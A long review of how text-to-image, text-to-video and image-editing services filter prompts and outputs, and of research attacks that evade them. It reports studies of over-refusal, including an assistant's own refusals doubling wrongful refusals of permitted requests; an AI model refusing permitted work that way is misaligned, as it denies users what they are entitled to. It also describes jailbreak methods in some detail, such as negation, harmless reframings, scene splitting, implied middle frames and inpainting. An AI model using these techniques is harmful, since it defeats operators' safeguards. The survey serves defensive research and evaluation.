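Operators can keep adding new wordings to a prompt filter's training data, but the filter still has to assess a picture before it is generated. Its only input is the text, which leaves much of the picture unspecified.

### One prompt, two interpretations

The filter and the generator are usually different models, so they may interpret the same prompt differently. Villa and colleagues studied this in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. They put 42 prompts from earlier attacks into 27 languages and combined each with three opening phrases, which gave 3,402 prompts. DALL-E 3 accepted 1,750 of them, or 51%.

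DALL-E 2 first checked prompts against a fixed list of words. When Villa and colleagues sent it 25 forbidden words and names, it refused each within a quarter of a second. It also refused misspelt versions but took longer, probably because a second, slower filter caught them.

DALL-E 3's rewriting model often made prompts milder. For 33 English prompts that the service accepted, rewriting lowered a toxicity score by 64% on average. DALL-E 3 and DALL-E 2 also differed in which prompts they refused. Out of 84 prompts, DALL-E 3 rejected 11 that DALL-E 2 accepted and accepted 8 that DALL-E 2 rejected.

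DALL-E 3's language model and image generator handled negation differently. The language model had instructions not to name public figures, but it kept a name if the prompt asked for that person not to be shown. The word "not" barely changed the output of the generator's CLIP encoder. Villa and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.956 between a prompt with the word and the same prompt without it. They suspect that CLIP learned this from captions, which describe what a picture contains and rarely what it lacks. If a service bans pictures of dogs, its filter might approve "a park without dogs" and the generator might then draw dogs. Villa and colleagues illustrated the effect with only two pictures, so it is unclear how often it occurs. Generators with better text encoders probably handle negation better.

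Some rarer languages also had much higher acceptance rates than English, though others did not. Prompts in one of them produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as the English prompts, and prompts in another produced more than 1.4 times as many. Developers do most of their safety training in English, and this training carries over poorly to languages with little training text.

Villa and colleagues proposed six countermeasures:

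- Delay refusals so that they take as long as successful requests and do not reveal which filter objected.
- Delete the rewritten prompt from the conversation once the generator has used it.
- Translate prompts into a widely used language before filtering them.
- Keep a temporary list of rejected prompts and refuse exact repeats immediately.
- Send the user's browser only the information it needs.
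- Use the same filters on old and new models.

These six measures require few resources, but most of them only make the filters harder to study. Translation most directly helps a filter interpret the prompt. None of the six deals directly with negation.

### The filter-generator discrepancy

In *Mind the Gap*, published in August 2026, Li and colleagues call this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. Let A_F(x, c) be how easily the filter recognises a concept c in the prompt x, and A_G(x, c) how easily the generator does. A changed prompt x′ exploits the discrepancy if

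A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

For example, a new wording might lower the filter's score for "dog" from 0.95 to 0.10 but the generator's score only from 0.90 to 0.85.

An outsider cannot measure either quantity on a hosted service, so Li and colleagues estimate both with public models. They score each candidate prompt with two filters of different types and use the higher risk score, which favours prompts that would pass both. They use CLIP similarity in place of the generator. A program then varies and recombines the prompts.

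The researchers tested the attack with 150 prompts, 120 of them for adult content. Each of the six target pipelines paired one of two prompt filters (a small text classifier or the language model ShieldGemma) with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers also reran five older attacks, including PGJ, which replaces sensitive terms with descriptions of things that look similar, and U3-Attack, from *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*. The table shows results averaged over the six pipelines, with ASR-4 as measured by two automatic judges.

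| Attack | Bypass rate | ASR-4 (MHSC) | ASR-4 (Q16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' attack | 62.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| PGJ | 49.0% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 46.7% | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.0% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 17.3% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| U3-Attack | 14.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

Some older attacks had looked much stronger when they first appeared. Villa and colleagues cite a success rate of 57.15% for SneakyPrompt against DALL-E 2, and MMA-Diffusion reached 83.37% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

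MMA-Diffusion's original test used a simple filter. In the new test, the text classifier let through only 2.67% of the attack's strings, while ShieldGemma let through 32%. Nearly all the strings that passed ShieldGemma produced an unsafe image on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model they were computed for. ShieldGemma let through 59% of Divide-and-Conquer's prompts, but MHSC found an unsafe image for only 13% on the same generator. The descriptions in these prompts had become so vague that the generator often failed to draw the unsafe content the filter had missed.

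The new attack had some advantages in this comparison. Li and colleagues chose the settings for every method, their two stand-in filters were the same general types as the two target filters, and none of the pipelines had an image checker. But the attack also worked on GPT-image-2, whose safeguards are unknown. In a small sample, 93% of the attack's prompts passed, and ASR-4 was 27% or 40%, depending on the judge.

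Li and colleagues suggest that developers align the filter's representation of a prompt with the generator's. That should help against prompts the filter misunderstands, but not against prompts that are harmless on any reading and still produce unsafe images.

### Harmless descriptions of a forbidden picture

A sculptor, a medical illustrator and someone trying to get around a ban on nudity may all describe the same picture. In an April 2026 study, Mustafa and colleagues sorted prompts of this kind into five families. They wrote the prompts by hand in ordinary language, then made 150 attempts per family on each of Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen.

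| Family | How it frames the subject | ASR on the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | As an object made of a harmless material | 69–74% |
| Artistic reframing | As a version of a known artwork or tradition | 60–69% |
| Ambiguous action | As a threatening detail in a friendly story | 59–63% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | As a scientific or medical illustration | 50–57% |
| Lifestyle aesthetics | As part of a detailed fashion or subculture scene | 49–54% |

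The study's headline figure of 74.47% comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion, with four images per prompt. It is the result for material substitution when the Q16 classifier judged the images. The MHSC classifier gave 66.89% for material substitution.

Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success may not match the companies' policies. A company that bans nudity may well allow a nude statue, so some of the "successful" attacks may have broken no rule. Four of the 20 success rates behind the table do not correspond to a whole number of successes in 150 attempts, so they may be averages.

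Even so, the study identifies a problem for prompt filters. If an operator allows art and medical illustration, the filter has to accept many of these prompts, and only the finished picture will show whether it breaks the operator's rules.

### One prompt, many pictures

The picture G(x, z) depends on both the prompt x and the random starting noise z, but the prompt filter checks only x. To guarantee that no dog ever appears, the filter would have to reject every prompt that produces a dog for some z, including the family picnic and probably most other outdoor scenes.

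If each image breaks the rules with probability p, and the images are independent, the chance of at least one violation among n images is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a harmless prompt produces a violation in 3% of images. A service that returns four images at a time will then return at least one violation in 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5% of sets. If 3% is instead an average over many prompts, fewer sets may be affected. In the extreme case, 3% of prompts would always produce a violation and the rest never would, so only 3% of sets would contain one.

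In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues measured how often four open generators produced unsafe images. With ordinary captions of everyday objects, an automatic classifier judged 0.5% of the images unsafe, though some of these may be false alarms. If that rate were the same for every caption, about 2% of sets of four would contain an unsafe image. With prompts collected from 4chan and a public prompt gallery, between 15.83% and 50.56% of images were unsafe. The study's overall figure of 14.56% depends on how many harmful prompts it included.

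Harmless prompts that sound risky produce harmful images more often than everyday prompts do. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sent such prompts to five systems and had three vision-language models vote on the images. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 10.8% of the prompts produced harmful images. The 3% in the example is therefore high for everyday requests but low for requests on sensitive subjects.

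### Is prompt filtering impossible in principle?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that filters for language models have limits that training cannot remove. They call a filter semantic if it judges a text's meaning rather than its words. Their argument applies only partly to images.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with prompts that contain programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind, so a filter may be unable to predict reliably what such a prompt will produce. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It matters even less for a diffusion model, which takes a description and stops after a fixed number of steps. The operator can always see what a given prompt and noise will produce by running the generator,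 but this gives up the main advantage of a prompt filter, which is that it takes little compute.

Their central theorem concerns outputs. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. A user invents a reversible code and tells the language model to answer in it. The code can turn a forbidden answer into a text that the filter permits, and the user can turn it back. Since the filter does not know which codes the user knows, any permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise. If P is the set of permitted texts, a consistent filter has only two options:

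P = ∅ or P = all texts

The proof has two premises. The first is that a coded version of forbidden content is also forbidden. This is as reasonable for images as for text, since a scrambled picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog to anyone who can unscramble it. The second is that the model can apply any code the user describes. An ordinary image generator cannot do this to its own pixels, although a conversational system that can also run programs might come closer. Even where both premises hold, the theorem is about checking outputs and does not show that checking prompts is impossible.

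Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user requests harmless pieces separately and assembles them into something forbidden. This idea carries over best to image generators, because anyone with an image editor can combine pictures, and a filter that checks one request at a time never checks the combined image. The user needs to know how to combine the pieces, and the generated pieces have to contribute something to the forbidden result. For example, someone who generates an empty park and pastes in a photograph of a dog has got only the park from the generator.

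The paper therefore does not prove that prompt filters must fail for images, and the practical evidence against relying on them alone is stronger than the theory. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, by controlling who can use what and monitoring users. They also consider accepting only pre-approved prompts. The dog-free service could do that by fixing the starting noise for each prompt on a list and checking every picture in advance, but users could then get only those pictures.

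### What prompt filters do well

Most people who ask for a forbidden picture probably ask plainly, and services refuse many of these requests. Cheng and colleagues sent the five systems 1,785 plainly harmful prompts and 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded risky, but used smaller samples for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. The refusals in the table include those by image checkers.

| System | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
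|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 76.3% | 51.7% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 57.2% | 18.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Imagen-3 | 48.6% | 29.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an added image checker | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The four hosted products refused at least 98.5% of the harmful sexual prompts, but they did much worse on other subjects, such as copyright.

Some violations are visible only in the prompt. A picture of a house looks harmless unless the viewer knows the user asked for a particular stranger's home. FLUX1.1-Pro, which according to Cheng and colleagues relies on an image checker, refused 97% of the harmful violent prompts but only 10% of those about individuals' privacy. DALL-E 3, used through the API, also had a language model check the text, and it refused 55% of the privacy prompts.

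The prompt also records what the user wanted. If a dog appears in a picnic scene, the picture does not show whether the user was trying to get one, but five earlier requests for dogs would suggest it. Villa and colleagues suggest that operators that already monitor accounts for similar requests could also look for requests that are alternately refused and fulfilled, but they warn that such monitoring may create privacy risks.

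### The price in blocked requests

A crude word filter on the dog-free service would block a request for a hot dog stand. Better filters make fewer such mistakes, but when few requests break the rules, even a low error rate can block more harmless requests than forbidden ones. Suppose 1% of a million requests ask for dogs, and the filter blocks 75% of those and 2% of the others. It will block 7,500 requests for dogs and 19,800 harmless ones.

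Cheng and colleagues found that systems that protected better against harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The table's refusal rates for harmless prompts are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the API, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this reflects a stricter policy for the general public.

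Some refusals did not improve safety. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless ones more often (74%) than harmful ones (67%). In one pair of prompts, a system refused a video game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a realistic version. The filters may have reacted to how explicitly a prompt described the activity and given too little weight to its context.

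Cheng and colleagues also tried having a language model reword the harmless prompts before submitting them. For illegal activities, this cut refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

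## Video generators, 2024 to 2026

A video prompt leaves even more unspecified than an image prompt, because one or two sentences have to cover several seconds of movement and the generator fills in the rest. The video can therefore violate a safety policy through a movement, the order in which things appear, or a transition that the prompt never describes, even when every sentence of the prompt and most frames look harmless.

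*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls this temporal risk. An action may be harmful even if each of its frames is harmless. Something objectionable may also emerge as one thing turns into another, or harmless pieces, such as subtitles, may take on a forbidden meaning when shown in sequence. One of the paper's examples is a billboard that shows a swear word one half at a time. Similarly, if the dog-free service also banned the written word "dog", a sign that showed "do" and then "g" would break the rule, although no single frame would.

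### How often a checker misses a short violation

Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, describe a typical video checker. It samples frames from the finished video, runs an image classifier on each, and rejects the video if any sampled frame is harmful. Suppose it inspects one frame in every N, and a violation lasts L frames, where L is smaller than N. If the violation is equally likely to begin at any point, then

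P(miss) = 1 − L/N

A checker that inspects every 24th frame of a video has a 50% chance of missing a dog that appears for 12 frames (half a second at 24 frames a second) and a 75% chance of missing one that appears for 6 frames. Inspecting every 12th frame would catch all of the 12-frame appearances and half of the 6-frame ones.

Checking every frame would close this gap, but it takes longer. The smaller LlavaGuard model needs 0.075 seconds per picture, so checking all 240 frames of a ten-second video would take 18 seconds of processor time, compared with 0.75 seconds for ten frames. False alarms also add up, as they do when a checker inspects a picture in parts. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless frames and its errors were independent, it would reject 10% of harmless videos when checking ten frames and 91% when checking all 240. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring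 frames look alike and the checker will tend to make the same mistake on them.

Checking more frames does not help with the sign that spells "dog", because each frame passes on its own. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) describes text-to-video filters in its subtitle as "blind to harm in motion". To catch such cases, a checker has to compare frames and work out what happens between them.

### The first broad benchmark

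Miao and colleagues collected 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, including sexual content, violence, public figures, copyright and temporal risk. They took 2,325 prompts from a database of real users' requests, had GPT-4 write 1,230, and produced 845 with attacks designed for image generators. They generated four videos per prompt on each of four models. GPT-4 judged one frame from each second of video, while 60 volunteers watched full videos, and at least three people rated each one.

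The table shows the share of videos that GPT-4 judged unsafe in four of the categories.

| Model | Safeguards | Explicit sexual content | Gore | Political content | Temporal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Prompt filter | 22.3% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 81.3% |
| Gen2 | Video checker | 0.4% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 10.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Both | 0.1% | 19.4% | 70.2% | 2.7% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | None | 49.2% | 57.4% | 31.8% | 3.7% |

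The two models with a video checker blocked nearly all explicit sexual content. Pika's prompt filter worked better on political content, which is easier to detect from keywords. Open-Sora had no safeguards but made fewer political videos than Gen2, partly because it was bad at generating them.

Miao and colleagues explain the temporal results in the same way. Pika could produce complex movements and changing subtitles, while the other three models mostly could not. They predicted that such risks would grow as generators improved. Two years later, Peng and colleagues ran prompts from the benchmark on Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance and Kling 1. Between 18% and 58% of the prompts in the three temporal categories produced unsafe videos. The prediction seems to have been right, although the two studies used different judges and different selections of prompts.

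GPT-4's verdicts agreed fairly well with the volunteers'. The correlation was 0.826 on average and above 0.8 in eight of the 12 categories. It was lowest for disturbing content, at 0.602, perhaps because GPT-4 did not recognise frightening scenes without blood.

The correlation was highest for temporal risk, at 0.889, even though GPT-4 saw only three or four frames from most models' videos. The high correlation may largely reflect the gap between Pika and the other models, which any reasonable judge would notice. For Pika alone, the volunteers judged 90.6% of the temporal-risk videos unsafe and GPT-4 only 81.3%, so the sampled frames probably left out some violations.

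### Attacks that use time

*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide a forbidden story into two to five scenes and describe each one harmlessly. The generator joins the scenes, which together fit few stories other than the forbidden one. For prompts about gore, OpenAI's moderation model gave the originals an average harm score of 0.61, the full split prompts 0.35, and the individual scenes 0.11. A filter that reads each scene separately would therefore do even worse than one that reads the whole prompt.

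If an attempt fails, the program rewrites one scene and tries again, up to 15 times in all. These retries account for most of the attack's gain over the original prompts. On Google's Veo 2, the original prompts succeeded 33.1% of the time, split prompts 42.7% with a single attempt, and the full attack 78.2%.

When the program tried new sets of scenes without learning from earlier failures, Lee and colleagues measured a success rate of only 46.4% over five tries. If each set had an independent 42.7% chance, the rate would have been 94%, so some requests evidently stayed difficult however the program split them. Revising a scene after each failure raised the five-try rate to 60.9%, so an operator can weaken the attack by revealing less about why a request failed.

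Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, used prompts that describe only the first and last frames, in indirect language, so the generator has to fill in what happens between them. For example, a prompt to the dog-free service might describe a video that begins with a sandwich on a picnic blanket and ends with an empty plate and muddy paw prints. The prompt doesn't mention a dog, but the generator will probably draw one in between.

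When Chen and colleagues added a description of the middle frame, the attack's success rate fell from 52% to 35% on PixVerse and from 60% to 37% on Hailuo, so leaving that frame out of the prompt contributes a good deal to the attack. The attack's improvement over earlier work was smaller. The earlier attack VEIL, which uses harmless descriptions of things such as sounds to suggest a forbidden scene, had already reached 44% to 48% on the same four services.

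Peng and colleagues also describe only what comes before and after the forbidden event, but they search for good descriptions on their own computers. A language model predicts what would happen in between, and the program sends only the most promising prompts to the video service. The method needed an average of 2.46 videos per request on Veo 3.1, compared with 5.28 when it searched the text without checking videos along the way.

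| Attack | Success rates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Hailuo 84.1%, Kling 1.0 78.6%, Veo 2 78.2%, Luma Ray2 77.2%, Sora 2 68.6% | Up to 15 attempts; 5.54 on average on Veo 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Hailuo 02 60%, PixVerse V5 52%, Kling 2.1 49%, Seedance 1.0 45% | Not reported |
| Peng and colleagues | Veo 3.1 69.6%, Kling 1 64.6%, Seedance 61.3%, Sora 2 60.4% | 2.46 videos on average on Veo 3.1 |

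These rates are not directly comparable. When Peng and colleagues reran scene splitting on Sora 2, it succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 68.6% in Lee and colleagues' test. The rerun included three categories that the earlier test left out, among them public figures and copyright, where every attack does badly. Without those three, the success rate rises to 61.1%, so the choice of categories accounts for about half of the difference.

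The low query counts can also help attackers evade account monitoring. A service that flags an account after five refusals might never flag an attacker who needs two or three videos per request.

### A common test with few queries

*TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks under equal conditions. The researchers ran CogVideoX-5B, an open model, on their own computers and added a language model that blocked openly unsafe prompts. Each attack could make at most ten submissions per request, including blocked ones, across 70 requests. To count as a success, a prompt had to pass the filter, and the video had to match the original request and show the forbidden content for more than a moment.

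The TempQ-Jail attack generates 40 candidate prompts per request using ideas from several older attacks. A small model trained on 450 earlier examples predicts which candidates will work, and the attack submits the most promising ones first.

| Attack | Success within 5 queries | Success within 10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| T2V-OptJail | 44.3% | 57.1% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 43.4% | 61.4% |
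| Peng and colleagues | 26.6% | 38.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 12.9% | 24.3% |

After ten queries, TempQ-Jail had succeeded on about three more of the 70 requests than Divide-and-Conquer, an image attack from 2023. It also used only about half a query less per request than the best older attacks. If each of the 450 training examples took one query, an attacker would have to make about 900 requests to save as many queries as the training used.

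The poor results of the three attacks built around time are more surprising. The filter blocked none of the prompts from Chen and colleagues' attack, yet 84% of the submissions produced a safe video, so the filter was not the main obstacle. CogVideoX-5B may have been too weak to fill in the missing story. Fang and colleagues also generated only 17 frames per video, or about two seconds, which leaves little time for a story in several scenes. They fixed the order of each attack's prompts in advance, so scene splitting may have lost the benefit of revising a prompt after a failure. The test is therefore good evidence that these attacks depend on a capable generator, but weak evidence that they would fail on Veo or Sora.

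### A picture and a sentence

Many services let users upload a picture and describe what should happen next. The picture and description can together produce a forbidden video even if each is harmless alone. On the dog-free service, for example, a user could upload a photograph of a kennel and ask for its occupant to come out.

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 pairs of pictures and prompts in ten categories. In one example, the pictures show two presidential candidates and the prompt is to make them hug, which would produce a fake scene that could mislead voters. GPT-4o scored how unsafe the resulting videos were, and another model scored their quality, chiefly how well they followed the prompt.

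| Model | Unsafety score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |

The two commercial products, Kling and Runway, had the lowest unsafety scores. But Runway's model also had the lowest quality score and did poorly on a harmless request for a woman dancing on a road, so some of its apparent safety may come from failing to do what users asked. All five models are older than Veo 3.1 and Sora 2.

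Ma and colleagues tried a text guard on the prompts and LlavaGuard on the pictures. Neither was enough alone, and the researchers report an 80% failure rate across seven of the ten categories. A picture of hands beside a knife could start a video of cooking or of a stabbing, so a guard has to consider the picture and the prompt together.

They also tried two existing attacks, translating the prompt into Chinese and rewriting it with Ring-A-Bell. In the self-harm category, the text guard caught 9% of prompts after translation and 13% after Ring-A-Bell, down from 35%. But on CogVideoX the unsafety score also fell, from 70.8 to 32.0 with translation and 40.5 with Ring-A-Bell. The quality score dropped in 10 of 12 comparisons across two categories and three open models. The altered prompts were harder for both the guard and the generators to interpret, which makes such attacks less useful on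 video. Generators that handle Chinese or garbled text better may not offer the same protection.

### What the deployed safeguards stop

OpenAI screened both prompts and finished videos for Sora 2. Chen and colleagues report that PixVerse and Seedance also check both, while Hailuo and Kling check only the video. Their attack still succeeded at least 45% of the time on each of these four services.

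Sora 2's safeguards were much stronger against sexual content than against violence. Lee and colleagues' attack raised the success rate for explicit sexual content from 0% with plain prompts to 10%, but it succeeded 95% of the time for violence. Peng and colleagues' attack raised the rate for explicit sexual content from 4% to 42% and succeeded 86% of the time for violence.

However, some of those violent videos may not have broken OpenAI's rules. The researchers used the benchmark's definitions, under which a video is unsafe if it depicts physical aggression or an illegal act such as theft, as many crime films do.

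Video generators seem to have become better at blocking unauthorised videos of public figures. In 2024, the four models that Miao and colleagues tested produced such videos for 85% to 100% of the prompts in that category. On the services that Peng and colleagues tested, plain prompts of this kind succeeded only 2% to 10% of the time, and their attack succeeded 16% to 36% of the time. New filters are a more likely explanation for most of the drop than the one Peng and colleagues suggest, which is that recognisable faces are hard to generate. Much weaker models generated them in 2024.

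Sampling frames may still work as a defence despite the successful attacks. Peng and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5, only one frame per second, and it still detected the violations, although they also gave it a prompt, which may have helped. A service that ran a similar check on its own videos could probably have stopped many of the violating videos. The companies may use weaker checkers to save money, or they may permit some of this content.

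### Defences built for video

*T2VShield* (Fang et al., 2025) protects an existing generator without retraining it, because retraining is expensive and can spoil harmless videos. It cleans up the prompt before generation and checks the finished video for risks. SafeWatch (Chen et al.) is a guard model for finished videos. Operators can adapt its policy, and its verdicts come with explanations that refer to what the video shows.

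*TrajShield* (2026) is aimed more directly at prompts that leave out the middle of the story. Before generation, it infers the events the prompt implies, looks for where harm could arise, and changes the prompt to avoid it. For the picnic video, it might have a crow take the sandwich, so the user would still get a complete story instead of a refusal.

The paper reports that TrajShield improved safety on existing collections of video jailbreaks and stayed closer to users' harmless intentions than competing defences. But attackers had not written those prompts to evade TrajShield, and someone who knows how it works could look for stories whose dangerous part it fails to predict. Like any prompt filter, it also has to predict what the generator will draw. Its developers suggest combining it with a check on the finished video, which would catch some of the wrong predictions.

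## Editing pictures and generating them in conversation, 2024 to 2026

A user who uploads a picture to edit can leave most of the request out of the text. The prompt may say only "make this look real", which a prompt filter is unlikely to block, and the result depends on what the picture shows. People who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers could edit pictures this way from the start. Since 2025, conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini have offered editing to many more people, who can refine a picture over many messages.

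### How a diffusion model edits

Image-to-image generation starts from the user's picture instead of pure noise. The program compresses the picture into a latent grid x₀, mixes in some noise ε, and denoises the result as usual:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a sets how much of the picture the program keeps. With a = 0.64, the program multiplies the picture's values by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. If the picture has the value 1.0 at one position and the noise there is 0.5, denoising starts from 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. With little noise, the outlines and colours remain and the model fills in the details, while adding more noise gives the prompt more influence. A user of the dog-free service could upload a rough drawing of a dog, ask for a realistic photograph, and get a dog without typing the word "dog".

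Inpainting redraws only part of a picture. The user supplies a mask M, which is 1 where the model should draw and 0 everywhere else. In one common method, the program combines two versions of the picture after each denoising step:

x_t = M · (the model's version) + (1 − M) · (the original with the same amount of noise)

This restores the unmasked part every time, so the new content has to fit its surroundings. If the user masks the end of a taut leash and asks the model to complete the scene, the model will probably draw a dog.

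An image adapter is a small added network that lets a generator take a picture as part of the prompt. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the reference picture into embeddings, and the adapter feeds them to the generator through a second cross-attention:

signal = attention(text) + w · attention(picture)

The weight w sets how strongly the reference influences the output. For example, the reference could be a photograph of a dog and the text could be "a sunny afternoon in the park".

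In all three cases the generator works from the text and a picture, while a prompt filter F(x) receives only the text x. Training the filter on more wordings does not help, because the text itself is harmless. The operator has to inspect the upload together with the text, or the finished picture, or both. As with image-to-video generation, checking the text and the upload separately can miss a request that is forbidden only when the two are combined.

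### A harmless picture first

*ColJailBreak*, a paper presented at NeurIPS 2024, describes a program that replaces the forbidden part of a request with something harmless, has a commercial service generate that picture, and then uses an inpainting model to put the forbidden content back in. For the dog-free service, the program might request a cat on a beach and then replace the cat with a dog. The paper reports making unsafe images from harmless pictures generated by GPT-4 and DALL·E 2. The attack needs no adversarial prompt, so the service cannot stop it by updating its prompt filter.

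However, the service in this example drew only a cat, and an editing model without safeguards produced the dog. The attack is therefore better evidence that unrestricted editors are available than that the service's filters are weak. The failure would be more serious if one service performed both steps, but that service could check the edited picture before returning it.

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) describes an attack on image adapters that targets ordinary users. The attacker makes invisible changes to a picture so that the adapter's encoder gives it an embedding close to that of forbidden content, then posts the picture online. Someone else uses it as a reference and receives an unrequested forbidden image. The attacker needs access only to the image encoder, which is often public, and never has to contact the service, so account monitoring would flag the user instead of the attacker.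 The paper found that existing defences had limitations and explored pairing the adapter with an encoder trained to resist altered pictures.

### Generation inside the conversation

The image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT is part of GPT-4o. OpenAI describes it as autoregressive, meaning it predicts each piece of the picture from the pieces before it instead of removing noise. It can take several pictures as input and use the language model's knowledge. If a user writes "the same scene at night", the system identifies the scene from the conversation.

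OpenAI listed three sources of new risk: transforming uploaded pictures, photorealism, and following detailed instructions, including requests for text and diagrams. At the same time, it relaxed some of its rules. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by an OpenAI employee who works on model behaviour, describes a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm.

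For the DALL·E models, OpenAI tried to block every picture of a public figure. The new generator could depict adult public figures unless they opted out, though OpenAI still banned some pictures of them, such as erotic or hateful ones. This policy allows satire and history lessons, but it makes filtering harder because the safeguards must judge how a picture depicts a politician, not just recognise the politician.

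### What the assistant's refusals add

OpenAI's 2025 system card describes three layers of safeguards. The assistant can decline to call the image generator. If the assistant calls it, classifiers check the text and any uploaded pictures and can block the request. After generation, other classifiers and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies inspect the image.

OpenAI tested the system with and without refusals by the assistant. Outside testers wrote one set of conversations, including jailbreak attempts, and a program generated a second set. The third set consisted of text prompts meant to reflect real use. The table shows how often the system produced outputs that violated policy and how often it refused permitted requests.

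| Source of prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with assistant's refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with assistant's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated testing | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The assistant's refusals cut the unsafe rate by about a third on the outside testers' conversations, but more than doubled wrongful refusals. They made little difference to either on realistic prompts. Surprisingly, the realistic prompts had the highest unsafe rate even though nobody designed them to defeat the safeguards, possibly because they covered a different mix of subjects.

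For erotic content, adding the assistant's refusals to the filters reduced the share of outside testers' prompts that produced a violation from 2.9% to 2.1%, but it raised wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%.

### Real people, minors and artists

Editing makes it easy to misuse a photograph of a real person, as users of xAI's Grok did on a large scale. OpenAI's rules in 2025 were strictest for pictures of children. At launch, its service refused to edit realistic pictures of children, though it could generate new ones within the other rules. It compared uploads with known child abuse material, reported confirmed matches to the US clearing house for such reports, and banned the accounts responsible.

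To enforce the editing rule, OpenAI trained a classifier to sort uploads into those with a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. In a test with nearly 4,000 pictures, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic children. Only 80% of the pictures it labelled as children belonged in that group, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. At these rates, it missed about 33 children and wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as children. Young-looking adults would sometimes have been unable to edit their own photographs, which seems a reasonable trade-off for this rule.

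The assistant also refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Researchers had tried to remove such styles from models with concept erasure. OpenAI used refusals instead, and reported in its system card that the model could still imitate some artists. The company could therefore change the rule without retraining the model, but the protection depends on the system recognising the request.

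### What the 2026 tests measured

OpenAI's later cards give intent a larger role. In the April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI described the first check as a set of safety classifiers and the monitor of inputs and outputs as a model trained to reason about content policies. By September, the card for Images 2.5 described the first check as a language model applying the policy and said that the monitor also reasoned about the prompt's intent. The service analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits, so it can in principle block a picture and a prompt that are harmless separately but would produce a forbidden picture together.

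The table shows some of OpenAI's results by subject for Sunburst, one of the two versions of Images 2.5. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of forbidden pictures among prompts that led to either a block or a forbidden picture.

| Subject | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Share not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
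| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

The overall rate of 1.09% combines very different results for different subjects. The generator rarely turned a sexual prompt into a harmless picture, but the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest. For prompts about wrongdoing, the generator usually produced a harmless picture, and the safeguards missed about one in five of the rest. The true share could be higher, because some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures. The numbers are also small, since the percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 7 forbidden pictures from 245 prompts.

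One possible explanation is that a sexual picture is usually easy to recognise, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram or document.

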